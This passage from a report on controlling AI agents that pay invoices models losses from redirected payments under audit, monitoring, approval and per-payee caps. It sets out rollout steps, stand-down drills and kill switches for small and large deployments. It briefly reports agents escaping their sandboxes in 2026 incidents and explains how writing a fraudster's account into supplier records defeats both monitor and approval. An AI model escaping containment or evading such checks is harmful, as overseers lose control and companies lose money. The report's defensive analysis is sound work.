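| Audit alone, with discovery after one working day | 2,000 × €1,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Monitoring as well, with 45 minutes from the first bad payment to a complete stop | 250 × 0.75 × €1,000 | About €188,000 |
| Approval for new payees as well, with reviewers wrongly passing one in ten | €187,500 × 0.10 | About €19,000 |

These figures assume that the fraudster doesn't change the size or rate of payments, that the company recovers nothing, and that the monitor and the reviewers work independently. They also assume that the company hasn't limited which payees the agent can use. Changing one or two of these conditions can greatly increase the €19,000:

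| What changes | Money exposed |
|---|---|
| The fraudster raises payments to a cap of €350,000 an hour | About €26,000 |
| Reviewers pass 55% of bad payments, like the volunteers who saw only short descriptions | About €103,000 |
| The monitor never raises an alarm, and someone discovers the fraud after a day | €200,000 |
| The monitor raises no alarm and the approval gate does not recognise the payee as new | €2,000,000 |

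The time to discovery affects the result more than any other single assumption, but a failure of both layers is ten times worse. Both could easily fail if they use the supplier record to decide whether a payee is new. If the agent can write the fraudster's account number into existing suppliers' records, every payment will appear to go to a familiar supplier.

The €19,000 figure also depends on clerks deciding 188 requests in 45 minutes. One clerk taking three minutes per request would decide only 15 and wrongly approve one or two. That would expose less than €2,000, as long as the other payments waited. But a clerk who tried to keep up might wrongly approve far more than one in ten. The sudden queue should itself serve as an alarm, because requests would arrive about four times a minute instead of once every five minutes.

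The limit described earlier, €5,000 a day to any one payee, could do better than all of this. The payments service would refuse the sixth payment, less than a minute and a half into the fraud. The company would lose only €5,000, even if nobody noticed until evening. A fraudster with hundreds of bank accounts could get around that limit, so the company would still need the other layers.

### Identity, containment or no agent at all?

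Advice differs on what to do first. *Who Governs the Machine?* begins with identity, while some writers would first limit what agents can reach and others would first keep them away from high-stakes work.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out a plan that starts with six months of work on a registry, an owner for each agent and a controlled way to create new agents. It cites a vendor's model in which the share of non-human identities an organisation can see rises from less than 10% to over 99%, and calls this the largest single reduction in risk. But that percentage measures what the organisation knows about its agents, not how much damage they can do.

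The case for containment is that it limits damage from causes nobody has foreseen. In the opinion article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) rejects the kill switch and backs containment instead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. Scope also failed more often than any other layer in the 2026 incidents. Yet some of those agents escaped from their sandboxes, so containment needs monitoring too. It also needs identity once different agents require different limits.

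The strictest advice is to keep agents out of high-stakes work. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance also want organisations to introduce agents gradually. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, consider employment decisions, safety-critical production and autonomous high-value payments unsuitable starting points for smaller companies. Because small payments add up, a company should judge the stakes by how much the agent could do before someone stops it, not by the size of a single payment.

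The first step should be deciding which tasks not to automate, because that is the cheapest control. For the remaining tasks, the evidence favours containment over a long identity programme. A company with a single agent can easily do both, because giving the agent its own credential is a small job. A company with hundreds of unregistered agents should first impose limits that work without identifying the agent, such as a spending cap at the bank, and build the registry while those limits are in place.

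### An order of work for a small deployment

A company with one invoice agent and a few clerks could proceed like this:

| Step | Test that it works |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the task, the owner and the forbidden actions, and have the payments service enforce the limits | A test agent asks to change bank details and to exceed the payee limit. The service refuses both |
| 2. Give the agent its own credential and keep its log out of its reach | Someone who didn't build the system traces ten payments from the bank statement to the agent and its principal. An attempt to delete a log entry with the agent's credential fails |
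| 3. Set up a way to stop the agent and name the people who may use it | A clerk stops a test agent in the middle of a task. Its access and all its activity end within the target time |
| 4. Let the agent prepare payments for clerks to approve | Clerks catch the fake invoices that a manager has added to the queue |
| 5. Add alarms, then let the agent pay routine invoices alone | The company replays a known fraud on a test copy, and the alarm reaches someone in time |

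Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar progression. An agent at first only reads and drafts, then prepares actions for approval, and finally handles narrow standard cases while passing every exception to a person. They offer it as a concept and have not tested it in companies.

Automated alarms can wait until the last step because clerks see every payment at first. Clerks can practically do this only at low volume, so the company should start with about 100 invoices a day, which one clerk can check, and leave the other 1,900 to its existing process.

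Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls the test in the third step a stand-down drill. The article proposes giving agents access to real systems only after they pass the drill, and testing agents as a group if they work as a team.

### An order of work for a large fleet

A company with hundreds of agents can't begin by writing careful limits for each, because it probably doesn't know what they all do.

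| Step | Test that it works |
|---|---|
| 1. Cap payments, restrict internet access and block mass deletion for all agents | An unregistered test agent attempts each action and fails |
| 2. Find the agents and name their owners | The registry matches the programs running and the credentials in use |
| 3. Issue separate credentials and narrow permissions, starting with the most dangerous agents | Revoking one agent's access stops that agent and no other |
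| 4. Send tool calls through shared checks, logs and monitoring | A planted violation sets off an alarm every day |
| 5. Set up stops for one agent, a group and the whole fleet | A drill also stops sub-agents and clears queued work |
| 6. Send the difficult cases to people | Reviewers catch planted cases at normal workload |

In an interview with IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended that companies inventory their agents and divide them into small groups. A company could then, for example, stop the agents that pay invoices while those that handle customer support keep running.

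Published timetables differ widely. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) allows trading firms 30 days for an inventory, another 30 for monitoring and kill switches, and 30 more for review by model-risk staff and the board's risk committee. *Who Governs the Machine?* allows six months for the registry and related work. Its target is an owner for more than 90% of active AI identities, so a fleet of 1,000 could meet it with almost 100 agents without an owner. Neither timetable comes with results from companies that have followed it, but the shorter one would give firms a way to stop agents within two months.

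*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) advises large organisations to build shared controls instead of having every team invent its own. This saves work, but an error in the common gateway then affects every agent. The company should therefore keep at least one limit on agents, and one way of stopping them, that do not depend on the gateway.

The violation planted each day helps reveal a control that has silently stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a program meant to verify their own audit log checked nothing for fifty days but still showed as ready, because it had found no errors.

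### What another layer costs

Each layer adds protection but also blocks more legitimate requests. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, input and output filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the invoice company would wrongly block 98 payments a day, and a clerk would need almost five hours to release them.

A secure layer also has to refuse requests when it is out of service. If the agent needs three such layers and each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, at different times, the agent will be idle for about 1.5% of the day, which is roughly seven minutes, or 30 delayed invoices. Oswal and Cadeddu report other drawbacks in their own system, such as slower actions and the need to run an extra program alongside every agent. Connecting an agent to their controls took several times as much code as running it without them, although later agents could reuse most of that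 code.

The security company Check Point warns that people may also evade controls that interrupt them too often, according to ETN's Finnish news article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. The company suggests offering the agent a safe alternative when a control blocks an action. In its own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without controls.

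Whether a layer is worth its cost depends on the layers already in place. If each approval takes €2 of a clerk's time, 100 approvals a day for new payees and large sums cost about €50,000 over 250 working days. In the redirected-payments case, approval reduces the loss by about €169,000, so it saves more than it costs if such a failure would otherwise happen more often than about once every three and a half years. But if the company already limits each payee to €5,000 a day, approval saves almost nothing when the fraudster has only one account. It is still valuable if the fraudster can spread the payments over many accounts.

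Some agents need far fewer controls. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell a governance system, accept that checks inside the agent's own program are enough if it has only a few fixed actions, deals with nobody outside the organisation, and will never have to prove to an outsider what it did. An agent that files meeting notes might meet these conditions, but one that pays suppliers does not, because it deals with people outside the organisation.
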